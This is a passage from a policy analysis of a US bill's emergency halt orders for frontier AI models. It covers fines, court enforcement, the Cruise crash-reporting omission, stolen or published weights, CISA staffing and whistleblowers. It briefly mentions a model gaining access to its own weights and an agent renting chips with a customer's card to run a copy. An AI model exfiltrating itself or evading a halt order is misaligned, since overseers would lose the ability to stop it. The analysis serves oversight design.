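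A company deciding whether to obey would compare the fine with what it would lose by stopping. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, computing would take about $109 million of its $185 million in daily revenue, leaving $76 million. If Anthropic stopped every model and saved all its computing costs, it would lose that $76 million a day. If its contracts obliged it to keep paying for the chips, it would lose the full $185 million. A $20 million fine would cost less in either case.

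Most orders would probably concern one model, and stopping it would cost less. If the company saved nothing on computing, the maximum fine would exceed the lost revenue only for a model that earned less than $20 million a day. The fine is not the only deterrent, since defying an order would also damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

The European Union caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the cap lags a growing company's revenue by a year. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was therefore below $5.6 billion, and the largest EU fine it could face this year is below $170 million, which is less than nine days of penalties at H.R. 9917's higher rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of this year alone will raise the EU maximum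 to at least $1 billion in 2027. H.R. 9917's penalties are fixed amounts that do not rise with revenue.

Congress could instead set the maximum daily fine at twice the halted model's daily revenue, with a minimum for models that earn little. Disobeying an order could then always cost more than obeying it.

The bill's exception for technical defects corrected within 30 days also covers emergency orders. If a shut-off failed when the Secretary ordered a halt, the company might avoid up to $600 million in fines by repairing it on the thirtieth day. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

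### When a company refuses to stop

The Secretary can fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine could cover the days before the hearing, so delay would increase the amount, but the model could keep running in the meantime.

Companies may also challenge fines that an agency imposes itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must go before a jury to obtain civil penalties for fraud. The government could reply that in 1977 the Court allowed fines for workplace safety violations without a jury, and that a halt order is closer to those safety rules than to a fraud case.

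A court order is the faster way to stop a company that refuses to comply. H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court, even if the violation is only "about to occur". A judge can issue a temporary order within hours. If the company disobeys, it is in contempt, and the judge can jail the executives responsible or impose daily fines large enough to make the company comply. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld a $700,000 contempt fine against the miners' union, with another $2.8 million to pay unless it obeyed within five days. The Court said judges setting such fines should consider the defendant's resources, so a contempt fine for a rich developer can be much larger than H.R. 9917's maximum.

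This route depends on the Attorney General agreeing to sue. Government lawyers should prepare the court papers while the Secretary is still considering the order, so that a refusal does not cause another day's delay.

H.R. 9917 creates no crimes. Crowell & Moring describes a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. A prison sentence can deter an executive whose company could easily pay a fine. But prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually long after the emergency. Engineers who feared prosecution might also stop reporting their mistakes. Limiting the offence to knowingly disobeying a halt order would mostly avoid discouraging those reports.

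Withdrawing a company's licence works faster than fining it, because the company loses its right to operate without anyone having to calculate or collect a fine. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the FRONTIER Act would require developers to hold a licence, so the government would have none to withdraw.

H.R. 9917 does not let the Secretary order cloud companies to cut off a developer's access to chips, but a court order against the developer may also bind them. Federal court rules extend an injunction to anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the company it binds. A cloud company that knowingly kept a banned model running would arguably be covered. It might still hesitate to cut off the developer, which may be one of its largest customers, and Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. The government could avoid a dispute over whether the injunction covers cloud companies by naming them as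 defendants.

### What Cruise left out

A 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows how a regulator can be misled when it relies on a company's account. On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

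Cruise's staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that the video they played had ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to show officials the video without explaining it. Poor internet connections had interfered with playback in some meetings, and nobody had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

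On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with immediate effect. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. Federal penalties came about a year later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had omitted the dragging. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

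The two federal penalties together equal the maximum fine for one day of an ordinary violation of H.R. 9917. The permit suspension affected Cruise far more, and the DMV could impose it within weeks because the company needed a permit to operate.

The case also suggests how to question an AI company after a halt. Officials should copy the complete logs themselves rather than rely on a presentation, and ask specific questions in writing, such as whether any copy of the model is still running and who has access to it. A company can excuse an omission, as Cruise did, by saying it expected officials to notice, but a false written answer is much harder to excuse. CISA would still need a second source to check the answers. The Cruise crash left an injured woman and video footage, while a model running on an internal server may leave no evidence outside the company.

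### Models that an order cannot reach

Some models will be beyond the reach of a halt order even if every company obeys the law.

A halt order cannot recall weights that a developer has published. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs a terabyte of memory. That is more than most home computers have, but two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each can supply it. Websites could remove the weights and cloud companies could refuse to run them, but neither could stop a group that owned two such servers. The most effective control therefore comes before publication. Barnett and colleagues judge that developers could already give selected users controlled access instead of publishing the weights. They say that no one has built even a working prototype of a model that outsiders cannot retrain for dangerous uses.

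Someone who steals a model's weights can run them in secret. The police can seize the servers if they find them, and a cloud company can close the thief's account. H.R. 9917 would not require the developer to tell DHS about the theft. The bill counts a model gaining access to its own weights without permission as a loss of control, but theft by a person does not fall under any of its four kinds of covered incident. Congress could easily add theft to the list.

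Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but more than nine days at ten megabits a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The lower limit would not interfere much with a chatbot's text answers, though a very busy server might need more capacity. It also would not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a disk.

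A foreign developer could be a covered entity, because the bill's definition is not limited to American companies. The Secretary could investigate abroad where the law allows, but would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The United States could still block the developer's service in American data centres and app stores. This would keep some Americans from using the model, but would not stop the model from attacking their computers from abroad.

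Export controls on chips can make it harder for a foreign developer to build its next model, but they do not shut down the model it already has. Some restricted chips also get past the controls. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major customer of the chip designer Nvidia, helped to provide restricted chips to China. To halt a model running in another country, the United States would usually need that country's government to cooperate.

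Models that a company uses only internally are easier to reach physically, since the company and its servers may be in California. The FRONTIER Act would cover these models more clearly than H.R. 9917, but officials must first know that they exist, and there are no customers to report strange behavior. Barnett and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, much as regulators sometimes place compliance monitors in banks. Auditors with access to the computing schedule could see which internal models were running, although a company could still hide a small project from them.

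Copies on rented hardware are the easiest of these to stop, because the owner of the chips can end the rental at any time. A former employee might rent chips to run a stolen copy, or an agent might rent them with a customer's credit card. Finding the right account among thousands is harder. CISA could subpoena a cloud company's records, but it would first have to know which company to ask, and the copy could move to another one in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically feasible to track shipments of AI chips from the manufacturers. Officials could learn from such records who owns large numbers of chips, but not who is renting them today.

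### Whether CISA could do the work

CISA has lost many of the people it would need. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the agency has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures from a Senate hearing on November 19. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 positions. Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, declined to tell senators whether he would ask for more money.

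Six days after the hearing, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, the announcement left out how this would change the agency's total staff. Even if every new employee stayed, 600 would not replace the 1,000 who left. The administration's own budget proposal would also eliminate more positions than the hiring plan would fill.

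Hiring has been slow. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that recruiting them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Many candidates were still waiting for security clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA would therefore have to write H.R. 9917's first rules, due 90 days after enactment, mostly with its current staff.

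CISA's budget is also uncertain. The 2026 spending bill gives the agency $2.6 billion, including $20 million for hiring, which is $268 million less than the year before, according to *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In June the committee approved a 2027 bill with a further cut of roughly 10 percent, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity, TSA* (2026). The new Democratic majorities could reverse the cut, but the President would have to sign their spending bill.

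Enforcing H.R. 9917 would probably not take a large workforce, because the bill covers few companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. If the bill covered ten AI developers, two inspectors at each would make 20, and CISA might add 30 specialists to examine logs and chips. At an assumed $400,000 per person, including salary, equipment and overheads, the 50 staff would cost $20 million a year. The 2026 spending bill provides the same amount for hiring, and the maximum fine for defying a halt order is also $20 million a day.

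The harder problem is finding 50 people who understand frontier models and will work for the government. AI companies can pay them several times as much. More powerful models are also harder to oversee, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits. Purser told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Congress could let CISA pay above the normal federal scale and borrow experts from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit.

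Three House Democrats introduced a bill in September that would make CISA compare its staff and skills with its duties, including those related to AI. According to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*, the agency would have a year to report. If Congress passed this bill and H.R. 9917 together, the report could arrive nine months after the first shut-off rules were due. Congress should therefore fund inspectors through H.R. 9917, which currently provides no money for them.

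### Employees who report violations

An employee may be the first to know that a company has kept a halted model running. But H.R. 9917 does not protect employees who report violations. If a company fired an engineer for telling CISA about a hidden copy, she would have to look for protection in other laws.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who happened to notice that a server was still running might not qualify. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials when reporting a suspected violation. It would protect the engineer from a trade secrets claim over the logs she gave CISA, but it would not restore her job.

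The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), which Obernolte introduced and Lieu cosponsors, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations of federal law. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double back pay. The bill would also bar companies from using employment agreements to waive these rights. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares unless they promised in writing not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

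Broadband Breakfast reports that H.R. 3460 has been in the House Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. H.R. 8516, a broader package from Obernolte and Lieu, also includes support for AI whistleblowers. Neither bill has had a markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it. Since Lieu supports whistleblower protection, he could add it to H.R. 9917.

Congress could also reward whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a company defied a halt order for 30 days and paid the maximum $600 million, the same formula would give the whistleblower at least $60 million. That could persuade someone to risk a well-paid career, but it might also tempt them to wait while the fines grew. A reward that started at a set amount and shrank with each day of delay would avoid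 this.

Protection against dismissal works slowly because a court may take years to decide whether a company retaliated, but during a halt CISA needs to hear from employees within hours. The agency could require the company to send every employee with access to the model a copy of the order and a confidential number to call. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew facts that the DMV lacked, and a call from any of them could have corrected the account.
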